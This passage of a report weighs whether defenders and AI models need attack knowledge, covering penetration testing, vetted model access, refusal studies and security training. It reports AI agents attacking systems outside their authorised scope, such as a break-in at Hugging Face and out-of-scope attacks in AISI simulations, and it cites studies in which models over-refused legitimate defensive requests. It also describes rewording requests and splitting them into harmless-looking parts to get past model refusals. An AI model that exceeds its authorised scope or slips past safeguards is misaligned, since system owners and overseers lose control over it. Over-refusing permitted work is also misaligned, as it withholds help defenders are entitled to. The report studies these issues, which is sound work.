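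It would not cover the password in the configuration file, however, unless somebody had thought to include it. NIST quotes the computer scientist Peter Neumann's warning that measures of trustworthiness are meaningful only if the requirements are sufficiently complete. People who study attacks can point out what the engineers forgot to require. A general description is often enough, but sometimes they may have to reproduce a flaw to show that an assumption is false.

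### The argument for a narrow filter

This gives people who favour filtering a fairly strong argument. If administrators and programmers mostly use general concepts, an AI developer could remove only the most operational material from the training data, such as working exploits and step-by-step instructions for intrusions. The model would still learn from textbooks, configuration guides and descriptions of common mistakes. It could help a company list its machines, tighten its firewall, test its backups and rewrite old code in Rust.

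When a task calls for a particular fact, the user or a search tool can put it in the prompt. Deciding which flaws to fix first would require this anyway, because a model whose training ended in the spring can't know which flaws attackers started using in the autumn, however much attack material it has read. The administrator needs today's catalogue entry, which may be a few lines long.

Exploit work would go to vetted specialists with access to a more capable model. They would test designs, study new attacks and pass on what they learn as patches, safer settings and warnings. CIS already does much the same with its controls. For companies that fall behind because they have too few people to install all the patches, a filtered model that saves administrators time might help more than an expert on exploits.

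The proposal depends on the specialists reaching everyone who needs them, but they may never get to a small firm with obscure software. It also depends on users knowing which facts to ask for. An administrator who has never heard that intruders misuse the command shell won't look up how to restrict it, so the model has to be able to raise the subject unprompted. A narrow filter could preserve that ability, but a cruder one might remove even the guides that explain how to restrict the shell.

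Prevention also leaves out the people who work on intrusions that have already succeeded. In 1994 Ranum tried to extend his approach to their work with a log analyser that discarded every entry he knew to be harmless and showed him the rest. He called the method "artificial ignorance", and it turned up problems he would never have thought to look for. At the parts company, it might have shown the administrator the large transfer on the fourteenth night, or even the malware's first connection two weeks earlier. But the administrator would still have had to work out what the unfamiliar entry meant, and might have mistaken it for a badly configured backup and not investigated.

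## The case for controlling permission instead of knowledge: penetration testing

Another way to prevent misuse is to control who may act on which system, without restricting what anyone knows. Penetration testers and criminals do much the same things, but testers have the system owner's signed permission. If the parts company's contract had covered the invoice server, its tester could have uploaded a file with the same malicious name as the intruder's and read the same customer records.

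Zhuo and colleagues note that security professionals have long accepted penetration testing, while most AI developers avoid any offensive security work. Removing attack material from a model's training data takes it away from testers as well as criminals. A provider that checks permission can in principle help testers and refuse criminals. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the provider would need to know who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

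### From contract to retest

If the parts company had included the invoice server in the spring test, the work would have begun with paperwork. The scope lists the addresses, applications and accounts that the tester may attack. The rules of engagement set the hours, the forbidden methods and the person to call if something breaks. Somebody with authority over the systems has to sign, so if the server belongs to a hosting company, the parts company can't authorize the test on its own.

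The tester then finds out what runs on the server and looks for flaws. A scanner can compare version numbers with lists of known vulnerabilities, but the file-name flaw isn't on those lists because nobody has reported it yet. The tester has to suspect, from experience with similar programs, that this program might pass the file name to the operating system. The ten-second pause confirms it. A proof of concept is enough up to this point, and on fragile systems the rules may require the tester to stop there.

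The tester needs a working exploit when the company wants to know how much damage the flaw could do. The tester replaces the pause with a command that gives control of the server, then finds the database password and uses it to log in to the customer records. The rules might allow the tester to view one record as evidence but forbid copying the rest. The company then learns that the flaw and the password together expose every customer. Without the exploit, the report would describe a flaw in one server and might never mention the password.

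Afterwards the tester removes any programs and accounts left behind, ranks the findings and recommends repairs. The report has to explain how to reproduce each finding, so it could also help an attacker, and the company should store it securely. After the repairs, the tester checks the file-name flaw again with just the pause and some variations on it, and checks the database by trying the old password, which requires no exploit. A model that could reproduce flaws but not exploit them would therefore be useful for most of the test, but not for showing how far an intruder could get.

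### Red teams and AI testers

A penetration test usually looks for as many weaknesses as possible in an agreed set of systems, often with the administrators' knowledge. A red team picks a goal, such as stealing customer records, and tries to reach it unnoticed. The exercise tests both the machines and the people who watch the alerts, so only a few managers know about it. Red teams may also phone employees or pick locks. A stolen password sometimes gets them in without an exploit, but they still need to know how intruders avoid detection.

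AI agents can already do a good deal of ordinary penetration testing. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS, a system the researchers had built to coordinate several language-model agents, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its submissions were valid. One version cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. However, ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with graphical interfaces.

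The participants had at most ten hours of active work, while most real tests last one or two weeks, and there were too few participants for meaningful statistical tests. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved actions they would otherwise have blocked. The result therefore doesn't show whether ARTEMIS could have done a red team's job. Its price may matter more than its ranking, because if more small companies can afford penetration tests, many more people will have a legitimate reason to ask a model to attack something, and providers will have to assess many more claims of permission.

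### What the law counts as permission

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorised access. The tester's upload is legal with the owner's consent and may be a federal crime without it, even if every byte is the same. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they were entitled to obtain. A clearly written scope is therefore valuable to a tester.

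Some researchers look for flaws without asking the owner. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must work solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, try to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that kind of product or service safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet gets no protection. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop an owner from suing.

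Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 likewise makes unauthorised access a crime, and Parliament passed it without a defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering adding a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within certain safeguards.

### The arrests at the Iowa courthouse

Even written permission can be disputed. The Iowa Judicial Branch hired Coalfire Labs, a security firm, to test its computers and buildings. According to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the branch authorised physical tests at five locations. The rules of engagement allowed lockpicking as long as it caused no significant damage, according to *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*.

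On 11 September 2019, officers found the two testers at the Dallas County Courthouse. *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, by their lawyer (Diaz, 2026), says that six officers told them they were free to go. The sheriff, Chad Leonard, disagreed, arguing that the state had no authority to approve a break-in at a county building. The Judicial Branch then said that it had not expected the tests to include forced entry.

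The testers spent about 20 hours in jail. Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020) lists the charges as third-degree burglary and possession of burglary tools, and KrebsOnSecurity gives their bail as $100,000. Prosecutors reduced the burglary charge to trespass and dropped the case on 30 January 2020. The testers sued for wrongful arrest and defamation, and the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle for $600,000. De Mercurio and Wynn regard the settlement as confirmation that their work was authorised, although a settlement is not a court ruling on what the contract allowed.

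The argument was over whose permission counted, so a perfect record of the testers' movements wouldn't have settled it. The officers could at least read the contract and phone the client, whereas a language model often has only the user's word.

### What a model can know about permission

Anyone, including a criminal, can type "I am authorised to test this server", and a forged contract looks much like a real one. A model can't verify either from the text alone. In a March 2026 study for the company Scale AI, Campbell and colleagues found that such statements could backfire. Every request from the student competition was legitimate, but the models refused 21.8% of those that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't.

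The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a machine's settings more secure), an even higher rate than for malware analysis. The rates were 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of the others. The rate was 50.0% for requests that contained both such a word and a mention of authorisation.

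Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. A justification may alert a model that a request is sensitive, or the model may have learned that people who claim to be security researchers are often trying to trick it. Both are plausible, but students may also have mentioned their role mainly when asking for something risky. Refusals fell after the researchers deleted these mentions, which is better evidence that the mentions themselves caused refusals, because the tasks stayed the same. However, models' responses vary from one run to the next, so the models might have accepted some of the unedited requests on a second try.

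The study has other weaknesses. It tested three models from 2024, and their overall refusal rates ranged from 6.6% to 19.5%, so the results may reflect particular developers' choices. It sorted the requests by keyword and identified refusals by text patterns. "Training" was one of the keywords for authorisation, and "shell" counted as an offensive term even though administrators use command shells every day. The published rates imply that only about 5% of the requests, or some 120, contained an offensive term, and the 50.0% figure must be based on even fewer.

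The models were reacting to more than forbidden words. The researchers trained a program to predict refusals from a numerical representation of each request's overall meaning, and it scored 0.827 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A program that used only whether a request contained offensive-security terms or mentioned authorisation scored 0.572. A defender may therefore gain little by avoiding the word "exploit" if the question still resembles an attacker's.

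Linder and colleagues showed that attackers can benefit from the same reliance on wording. They asked three leading models to search a company's cloud storage for files that might contain passwords, download them and delete the activity logs. The models refused when the request came with an openly malicious introduction, which a sensible attacker would leave out, and complied when it came with a different one.

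### Vetted access

Providers can get better evidence of permission by checking customers before they send a request. OpenAI does this through its Daybreak programme. The levels below come from OpenAI's current rules.

| Level | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Code review, patching, general defence | No application needed |
| Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, detection engineering, incident response, patch validation | Individuals and organisations |
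| Daybreak Red | Penetration tests, red teaming, exploit development | Organisations |

Individuals have to prove their identity and protect their accounts with a physical security key. Even after approval, Blue customers face the standard safeguards on some of OpenAI's strongest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and Red customers need separate approval for the specialised GPT-6 Cyber.

An OpenAI demonstration from May 2026 shows how much the access level can matter. A user asks for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. GPT-5.5 with standard access refuses, while the same model with vetted access writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. When the user asks for an attack on a live web address, GPT-5.5 refuses even with vetted access. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for more closely vetted customers, writes a tool for the attack and tries it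 on a local test server. OpenAI trained that version mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable. The example doesn't show the model checking who owns the address.

The gap was larger in August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models responded to requests for advanced work, such as getting around a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95.0% of them, and the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.5%, or 2.0% with Blue access. The test measured willingness to respond, not the quality of the answers. But Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber in another OpenAI test, on finding and reporting vulnerabilities, so refusals seem to account for much of the difference. A penetration tester with Blue access would still run into nearly all of those refusals.

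Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. Other companies have also turned to vetting. Google gave a new model to vetted defenders first, and Anthropic expanded its verification programme to three access tiers in October (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Daybreak customers may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they are responsible for staying within the approved use. OpenAI can verify a customer's identity once, but each new target raises the question from the Iowa case of whether the person who gave permission had the right to give it. The rule is also stricter than the Justice Department's policy, which can protect a good-faith researcher who never asked the owner for permission.

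A small firm like the parts company doesn't have to apply for access itself. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes arrangements in which approved security companies can use the models on their clients' behalf. Each company agrees with its client on the limits of the work, and the safeguards can include logging and human oversight. The client never gets direct access to the model. This is close to how penetration testing has always worked, where a professional firm is responsible for what its testers do.

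An AI agent also has to obey the limits it is given. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI then built a test that puts easily hacked services near the real target and counts any attack on them as a violation. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber violated this limit in 5.51% of runs. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%, and never when it also had safety instructions.

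Other tests are less reassuring. OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and another lab's models went beyond the scope of a test by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, although the task description identified the permitted networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra, on which GPT-6 Cyber is based, carried out forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. But OpenAI's evaluations found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The scenarios differed, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, so both findings may be right.

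A company can avoid relying on the model to follow instructions. OpenAI advises customers to isolate their agents and enforce the scope with technical permissions. At the parts company, the tester could run the agent on a machine whose firewall lets it reach only the invoice server. The firewall would then block an attack on a supplier's network even if the agent misunderstood or ignored the contract.

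### Judging requests by their content

The proposal by Linder and colleagues to weigh a request's technical content gives little weight to the reasons the user offers. Most of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* summarises the proposal as five ratings:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out
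- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer would contain
- how much it would improve the user's defences
- how often legitimate users ask for such things

One of the paper's examples compares four requests by how much the model's help would contribute to an attack. Checking a private program for syntax errors contributes nothing, and looking for common security flaws contributes a little. Writing an exploit as well makes the contribution meaningful, and if the model also finds targets on the internet and attacks them, it does nearly all of the work. A provider could allow the search for flaws and refuse the attack on strangers without knowing anything about the user, whereas a blanket ban on "hacking" would stop both.

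The ratings can also separate requests that look almost identical. Making a program start automatically is common on Windows, and antivirus software can often spot abuse. Doing the same on Cisco network equipment is unusual, takes more expertise and is harder to detect. MITRE's catalogue puts both under the same technique, but Linder and colleagues' experts rated the Cisco request riskier.

The experts sometimes disagreed, and the researchers present the system as organised judgement rather than measurement. An attacker can also split a job into requests that each look harmless, as happened in an AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. Penetration testing raises a further problem because a tester and a criminal who both ask for an exploit for the invoice server have made the same request. Under a policy based only on content, a model has to help both or neither. Linder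 and colleagues suggest giving verified users more freedom, which would make permission part of the decision again. Providers could judge most everyday requests by content and keep identity checks for the smaller number that need a working exploit.

### Permission and open-weight models

All these safeguards need someone who can refuse. OpenAI can close a customer's account, inspect the logs and decline a request because it controls the computers that run the model. No provider can do this when an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machine. The law still applies to whoever uses the model, but it mostly takes effect after the damage is done, and only if the police can find and reach the attacker.

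Using permission controls to keep criminals away from the best hosted models is worthwhile as long as those models are clearly better at attacking than the ones criminals can still use. The benefit shrinks as open-weight models improve. An open-weight model's developer has to take precautions before release, and removing attack material from the training data is one of the few that last. That would also take the material away from penetration testers who run the model on their own machines, perhaps because a client forbids them to send its data to an outside provider. Their contracts would still allow them to use a working exploit, but they might have to write it without the model's help.

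## What job frameworks and training ask defenders to know

Penetration testers need detailed knowledge of attacks, but most defenders never carry out a penetration test. Governments have drawn up long lists of what people in other security jobs should know. Schools use these lists to plan courses, and managers use them to write job advertisements. The lists also give a rough idea of how many defensive jobs depend on detailed knowledge of attacks.

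### Three catalogues of security jobs

NIST maintains the best-known American catalogue, the NICE (National Initiative for Cybersecurity Education) Framework. It divides security work into roles and describes each role in short statements of its tasks and the knowledge and skills they require. The Incident Response role, for example, includes the task "Determine causes of network alerts", along with "Knowledge of cyber attack stages" and "Skill in capturing malware". The current version, *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), has 962 task, 693 knowledge and 556 skill statements, many of which appear under several roles.

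NICE used to cover offensive work too. CISA's *Knowledge of vulnerability assessment tools and techniques*, an entry from an older version, lists a role in the Cyberspace Effects category whose holders "penetrate targeted networks". In 2025 NIST cut the framework from seven categories to five and from 52 roles to 41, and dropped Cyberspace Effects. Penetration testing stayed, but CISA's *Perform authorized penetration testing on enterprise network assets* now assigns that task to only one role, Vulnerability Analysis.

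The US Defense Department (DoD) adapted an early version of NICE for its own staff and kept the offensive roles. Its *DoD Cyber Workforce Framework* (DCWF) has 74 roles, including Red Team Specialist, which the department approved in April 2025, according to the *DCWF Readiness Bulletin*.

The department also marks statements as core or additional for a role. DoD considers knowledge of penetration testing core for both software developers and vulnerability analysts. But an older guide, DoD's *541 Vulnerability Assessment Analyst Career Pathway*, lists carrying out or supporting these tests as an additional task for the analysts. So even a vulnerability analyst, whose job sounds much closer to testing than a developer's, may rarely run a test. DoD treats helping to write detection signatures as additional for cyber defence analysts and core for no role.

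The *European Cybersecurity Skills Framework (ECSF)* (2022), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, uses much broader categories, with only 12 profiles. Penetration Tester is a separate profile from Cyber Incident Responder and Digital Forensics Investigator, so authorised attacks are a specialism of their own. ISC2 (2025), an organisation that certifies security professionals, reports that 16 EU countries had adopted the framework as a national standard, a guide for training or a way of classifying jobs.

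### Eight roles compared

The NICE lists are detailed enough to compare roles by counting. The table's second column gives the number of statements that contain "attack", "exploit", "hacking", "intrusion", "malicious", "malware" or "penetration", including longer forms such as "cyberattack" and "exploitation". CISA published the lists for system administration and secure software development, both from the 2025 version. The other six come from *NICE Framework v2.2.0*, an unofficial compilation of NIST's current spreadsheet.

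The last column is a judgement, based on each role's tasks and skills, of the highest level of attack detail someone must bring to the job. It excludes details they can get from the evidence, such as the code of a captured program.

| Role | Statements with an attack word | A revealing statement | Highest level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System administration | 0 of 137 (0%) | "Maintain baseline system security" | General concepts |
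| Secure software development | 4 of 161 (2%) | "Conduct vulnerability analysis of software patches and updates" | Reproduction of a flaw |
| Infrastructure support | 4 of 74 (5%) | "Skill in tuning network sensors" | Recognition of attack traces |
| Threat analysis | 10 of 164 (6%) | "Skill in mimicking threat actors" | Working exploit or full intrusion |
| Digital forensics | 15 of 181 (8%) | "Perform tier 1, 2, and 3 malware analysis" | Recognition of attack traces |
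| Vulnerability analysis | 13 of 96 (14%) | "Perform authorized penetration testing on enterprise network assets" | Working exploit or full intrusion |
| Defensive cybersecurity | 29 of 205 (14%) | "Construct cyber defense network tool signatures" | Recognition of attack traces |
| Incident response | 17 of 106 (16%) | "Skill in identifying malware" | Recognition of attack traces |

Only three of the eight roles seem to need more than the ability to recognize attacks. This fits the more modest argument for attack knowledge, which is that filtering it out mainly hurts specialists.

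The roles whose statements contain the highest share of attack words do not always need the most detailed knowledge of attacks. Incident response has the highest share, but its statements are mostly about recognising and containing an attack, and CISA lists no penetration testing for it. Threat analysts have a much lower share because they spend more time collecting and writing up intelligence. But to imitate an attacker convincingly, they have to know how that attacker gets from the first foothold to the goal.

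A filter would have trouble separating these jobs. Half of the 96 statements for vulnerability analysis, including "Knowledge of cyber-attack tools and techniques", also appear under incident response. A developer who removed descriptions of attackers' tools to keep a model from running intrusions would also remove knowledge that incident responders need.

The counts are crude. They leave out an attack technique, "Skill in performing social engineering", and include "Knowledge of exploitation laws and regulations", which is hardly about technique. They also depend on how finely NIST divides the work. Incident response has separate skills for identifying, capturing, containing and reporting malware, and merging these four would lower the role's share from 16% to 14%.

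A listed knowledge statement also does not indicate how often or how deeply anyone uses that knowledge. The system administration list includes reverse engineering and signal jamming, which few office administrators are likely to use much. "Knowledge of cyber-attack tools" could mean recognising a tool's name in an alert or being able to write such a tool.

Some of the levels are debatable for the same reason. A developer who takes on the task "Design programming language exploitation countermeasures and mitigations" may need working exploits to test the design. Forensic analysts get their malware from the case, but they still have to understand it. CISA expects them to know about code obfuscation (making a program hard to read), anti-forensics and ethical hacking tools. They may be slow to see how someone has hidden a program if they have never tried to hide one themselves.

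### Learning by attacking

Security courses often cover attacks in more detail than the job lists do. Many use capture-the-flag exercises, or CTFs, in which the teacher hides a short piece of text, the flag, on a deliberately vulnerable system. A student who breaks in can read the flag and submit it as proof. In the simplest competitions, teams earn points by solving separate puzzles, such as breaking weak encryption or finding a hidden function in a program.

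In an attack-and-defence competition, each team runs a copy of the same vulnerable server. A team that finds a flaw can use it to steal flags from the other teams, and must fix its own copy before they do the same. Teams can also record the traffic reaching their server, recognise another team's exploit and copy it. In other contests, students only defend. Campbell and colleagues took the requests for their refusal study from one of these defence-only contests.

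*Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a 15-week university course taught through pwn.college, a platform developed at Arizona State University. The course's 396 challenges counted for 80% of the grade. Each challenge runs on its own Linux system, and the instructions become vaguer as the work gets harder. The early modules cover the command line, file permissions, web requests and databases. Later ones include firewalls, cryptography, reverse engineering and memory corruption. In one challenge, students inject a command into a vulnerable web server, exploiting the kind of mistake that let the intruder into the parts company.

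Such exercises are popular with teachers, and Tompkins and colleagues call them effective. But the researchers measured how many challenges students finished, which they warn does not necessarily reflect learning. A student may capture a flag by trial and error without understanding why the attack worked. The study also didn't test whether the course made students better at reading logs or repairing software.

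In 2003 the University of Calgary announced a course in which computer science students would write their own viruses. The university kept the students' programs in an isolated laboratory. It argued that people who want to stop viruses have to understand how viruses work and how their authors think. Antivirus companies replied that their analysts could learn from the many existing viruses, and some said they wouldn't hire people who had written new ones.

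The isolated laboratory addressed the risk that a virus would escape, but not the objection that writing viruses is unnecessary. Neither side seems to have compared analysts who had written viruses with analysts who had only taken them apart. The companies did not object to studying working malware, which their own staff did every day. They were therefore arguing against asking students to create malware, and their position gives little support to removing existing malware from a model's training data.

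### An AI tutor on a hacking course

Students often get stuck on open-ended exercises, and some give up. Mentors help, but courses rarely have enough of them. In spring 2025, Tompkins and colleagues added an AI tutor to the pwn.college course and collected 142,526 queries from 309 of the 720 students. The tutor used OpenAI's GPT-4o and normally received the student's latest saved file and recent terminal history with each query. The researchers instructed the model to guide students with questions and gave it no access to the solutions.

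| What the student wanted | Share of queries |
|---|---|
| To check or fix something | 34.7% |
| To give the tutor information, such as code or an error message | 21.8% |
| Help with carrying out a step | 17.2% |
| A way forward when stuck | 13.3% |
| To understand a concept or the challenge | 7.8% |
| The full solution | 3.5% |
| Something else | 1.7% |

Just over half of the conversations contained three queries or fewer. The researchers sorted the longer ones into two styles. Students in "proactive" conversations tended to start with specific questions, while those in "reactive" ones tended to start out confused, paste in code and errors, and wait for an explanation. About a quarter of the reactive conversations included at least one request for the full solution, compared with 11.8% of the proactive ones.

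Proactive conversations had equal or higher completion rates in all nine modules. The gap was under 1% on introductory material and 14.3% on the most advanced. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether proactive questions help students or better students simply ask better questions, so training everyone to ask proactive questions might not help. A tutor can also do harm if students rely on it too much. In an earlier experiment the researchers cite, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later did worse in exams without it than students who had never had access.

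The students liked having help at any hour but found the tutor less useful as the material became harder. This may partly reflect GPT-4o's limits, since current models are far better at security work. The researchers analysed the students' queries but left the tutor's replies for future work, so how often the tutor was wrong is unknown. Students can catch some wrong answers because a bad command doesn't produce the flag. A wrong explanation is harder to catch, since a student may capture the flag anyway and remember the error as fact.

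When students asked for a complete solution, the tutor usually pushed back as a teaching method, and told one of them that working step by step was crucial for learning. Refusals for safety reasons would be a nuisance on a course where the homework is to attack a server, but the study does not report how often safety rules blocked a legitimate question. Students also couldn't apply individually for OpenAI's Daybreak Red access, which is only for organisations.

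### Teaching without exploit material

A tutor trained without exploits could probably still have answered most of these students' questions. About 59% of the conversations took place in the four modules on Linux, encodings and permissions, web requests and databases, and computer architecture, and most of that material has little to do with working exploits. Any model that knows programming well can help with questions like the ones students asked, such as how to send a particular header with a web request, how to use a text function in a database query and why an assembly instruction produced an error.

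Another 20% of the conversations came from the modules on web security, reverse engineering and binary security (the study of flaws in compiled programs). A filtered tutor could still use general concepts to teach students why unchecked text can become a command, how a program can write past the end of a block of memory, and how to prevent both. This might be enough for an early exercise with detailed instructions.

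The difficulty would come later, when a student has a half-finished exploit that doesn't work. Debugging was the most common kind of query in the course, at 23.4%. A tutor that had never seen a working exploit might dismiss a sound idea because of a small programming error, or encourage an approach that can't succeed.

A teacher could make up for some of this by putting lecture notes and a worked solution into the prompt. But students would then try to get the solution out of the tutor, which is one reason Tompkins and colleagues withheld it. Notes on the general method, without the final input, would be a reasonable compromise, though they would help less when a student tries an approach the teacher hasn't thought of.

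Losing the exercises would matter for defence only if attack practice makes people better defenders. A university could test this by randomly assigning students to three courses of equal length. One group would attack systems, another would defend servers and investigate recorded intrusions, and a third would build and debug ordinary software. The third group is necessary because Miessler may be right that people who learn hacking mostly learn how computers work, in which case students could get much of the benefit without attacking anything.

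Some months later, all three groups would do the same defensive jobs on unfamiliar systems. They might trace an intruder's route through a set of logs, write a detection rule that doesn't also flag the nightly backup, and decide whether a patch removes a flaw. Graders who didn't know which course a student had taken would record mistakes, false alarms and time spent. The researchers would also have to follow up with students who dropped out, because a course that only the most talented students finish would otherwise look better than it is.

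If the first group outperformed both others, attack practice would have value of its own, and defence would suffer a real loss if a tutor couldn't support it. If the first group outperformed only the programmers, defensive exercises would be a good substitute, and a filtered tutor would need knowledge of attack traces but not of most working exploits. The results might also differ by task. For example, attack practice might help people check patches but do little for their work with logs.

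## Does recognising an attack require the ability to carry it out?

"Recognising an attack" can mean noticing that something is abnormal, naming the attack that caused it, or predicting what the next version of the attack will look like. Performing the attack is a separate ability. People who argue about whether defenders need to know how to hack often have different abilities in mind.

### Noticing, naming, predicting and performing

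Noticing an attack mostly requires knowing what is normal. Ranum's log analyser could have flagged the large transfer at the parts company without any descriptions of attacks.

Naming an attack requires a description to compare with the evidence. The malware analyst doesn't have to be able to write a remote-control program to look up the C2 domain in a published list, find that it belongs to a known family of such programs, and tell the incident responder what they usually do.

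Predicting is harder. *How It's Made* (Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi, 2026) gives an example involving phpinfo, a PHP function that displays a web server's settings. Site owners use it for troubleshooting, and intruders look for pages that leave it exposed. An obvious detection rule checks the requested web address for "phpinfo". It misses an attacker who encodes the address or finds the function on a page with another name, and it raises a false alarm when the request fails. A better rule checks for the word in the title of the page the server returns. On a scale that combines missed attacks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the better rule scored 1.0 and the obvious one 0.56.

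To come up with the better rule, a defender has to work out what the attacker can change and what has to stay the same for the attack to succeed. An attacker who wants to avoid setting off an alert on a guarded server has to work out the same thing. But an experienced web programmer could probably come up with that rule without ever having attacked a site, while someone who runs a ready-made exploit may not know which parts of it matter.

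The same kind of knowledge helps people judge suspicious emails. *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020), a review of research on online deception, describes a finding that non-experts rely more on visual details because they don't know that attackers can fake them. Learning that anyone can copy a logo helps an employee with this, but doesn't teach them to build a fake login page. The review also concludes that general technical knowledge doesn't necessarily protect people, so the knowledge that does may be quite specific.

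### Checking a solution and finding one

Checking a solution usually takes much less skill than finding one. Anyone who knows the rules can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, even if they could never have solved it. If recognising an attack were like checking a sudoku, defenders could do it without being able to produce attacks, and a developer could remove exploits from a model's training data without making the model much worse at detecting attacks.

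The analogy works best for things that an attacker can't avoid doing. An intruder who wants the customer records has to get them out of the network, so it makes sense to check for large transfers. But an attacker, unlike a sudoku, can adapt to the checks. The intruder could send the records in small pieces during working hours, when the transfers would look more like ordinary business. An attacker with a copy of a public detection rule can keep changing an attack until the rule no longer catches it.

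The rules of sudoku define a correct solution, but a detection rule only describes traces that some attacks leave, so it can miss attacks that leave different traces. The defender also has to find the attack among a huge number of harmless connections, whereas someone checking a sudoku is given a finished grid. Too many false alarms will make a detection rule useless even if it catches every intruder.

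### The SuriCap experiment

Teuwen and colleagues tested how much experience matters in writing detection rules. Their platform, SuriCap, gives people recordings of network traffic and tests the rules they write for Suricata, a widely used program that checks traffic against such rules. Sixty people, most of them master's students in cybersecurity, took part in five two-hour workshops. They had watched a video lecture that drew on training material from a commercial security operations centre, a team that monitors networks for attacks. Three experts from the centre did the exercises as a comparison group.

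The participants wrote 3,146 valid rules for a warm-up exercise and three attacks. For each attack, they could study the oldest recording and immediately see whether their rule caught it and whether it raised false alarms on harmless traffic. The researchers also ran hidden tests, which included newer and more evasive versions of the same attacks. These tests come close to measuring how well people can predict variants.

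Before the workshop, participants answered a questionnaire on network protocols, intrusion detection, Suricata and offensive security. The offensive security questions covered network scanning, persistence and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets malicious code to run in other visitors' browsers. Teuwen and colleagues found no significant effect of prior experience on the quality of the rules or on the time people needed to pass the visible tests.

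The participants' average recall, the share of malicious recordings that their rules caught, was 0.59. The experts' was 0.65.

| Exercise | Participants' average recall |
|---|---|
| Warm-up: a request for a named domain | 0.98 |
| Exposed phpinfo page | 0.51 |
| Malware download after a spam email | 0.37 |
| C2 traffic from a remote-control program | 0.52 |

The overall figure includes the warm-up, which nearly everyone solved. Without it, the average falls to about 0.47, so the participants' rules missed more than half of the malicious recordings of real attacks. Precision, the share of alerts that were correct, was much higher, at 0.88 to 0.96 for the three attacks. However, a rule that never raised an alert also received a perfect precision score.

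Professionals find this hard too. A published rule for the malware download caught only one recording out of four (a recall of 0.25). The recordings spanned more than two years of a single spam campaign, during which the attackers changed their domains and files. In the newest recording, they hid the download page under two layers of encoding. Most participants who passed the visible tests did not consistently improve on the hidden ones afterwards, and some attempts to make the phpinfo rule more general made it worse.

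Teuwen and colleagues conclude that inexperienced people may be able to write good enough rules after a basic lesson, and that they need more recordings to test those rules on. This is reasonable, but it doesn't mean attack knowledge is useless. The participants knew which technique they were looking for and had a recording of it, so they didn't have to notice or identify the attack themselves. The researchers also didn't study how people chose which features of the traffic to look for, which is probably where attack knowledge would help most.

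The experiment also had only 60 participants, many of them on similar courses, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Three experts are too few to show whether their slightly higher recall was more than chance. The questionnaire tested textbook knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack. One question, for example, was whether cleaning up user input can prevent cross-site scripting, which a student could answer without having tried such an attack.

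Experts may also have had little advantage because the newer variants were unfamiliar to everyone. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) cites experiments in other fields in which experts did about as well as novices on new problems where their ready-made rules didn't help. If models resemble people here, a filtered model whose prompt includes a recording of the attack and the technique's name might write a first rule about as well as an unfiltered one, but both might miss later variants of the attack.

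### Students who learned to attack

Mink (2009), in *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit*, came closer to varying attack skill itself. In March 2007 Mink ran two three-day security courses at RWTH Aachen University, grouping students by prior knowledge and then assigning them to a course at random. The courses had the same lectures but different exercises. Students on the attack course practised covering an intruder's tracks and capturing passwords from network traffic, while those on the defence course searched for such tracks and looked for programs that capture traffic.

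At the end, all the students examined a computer on which Mink had planted 12 security problems. One was a harmless file whose name made a scanner report a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence. Mink wanted to see whether students would believe the scanner without looking at the file.

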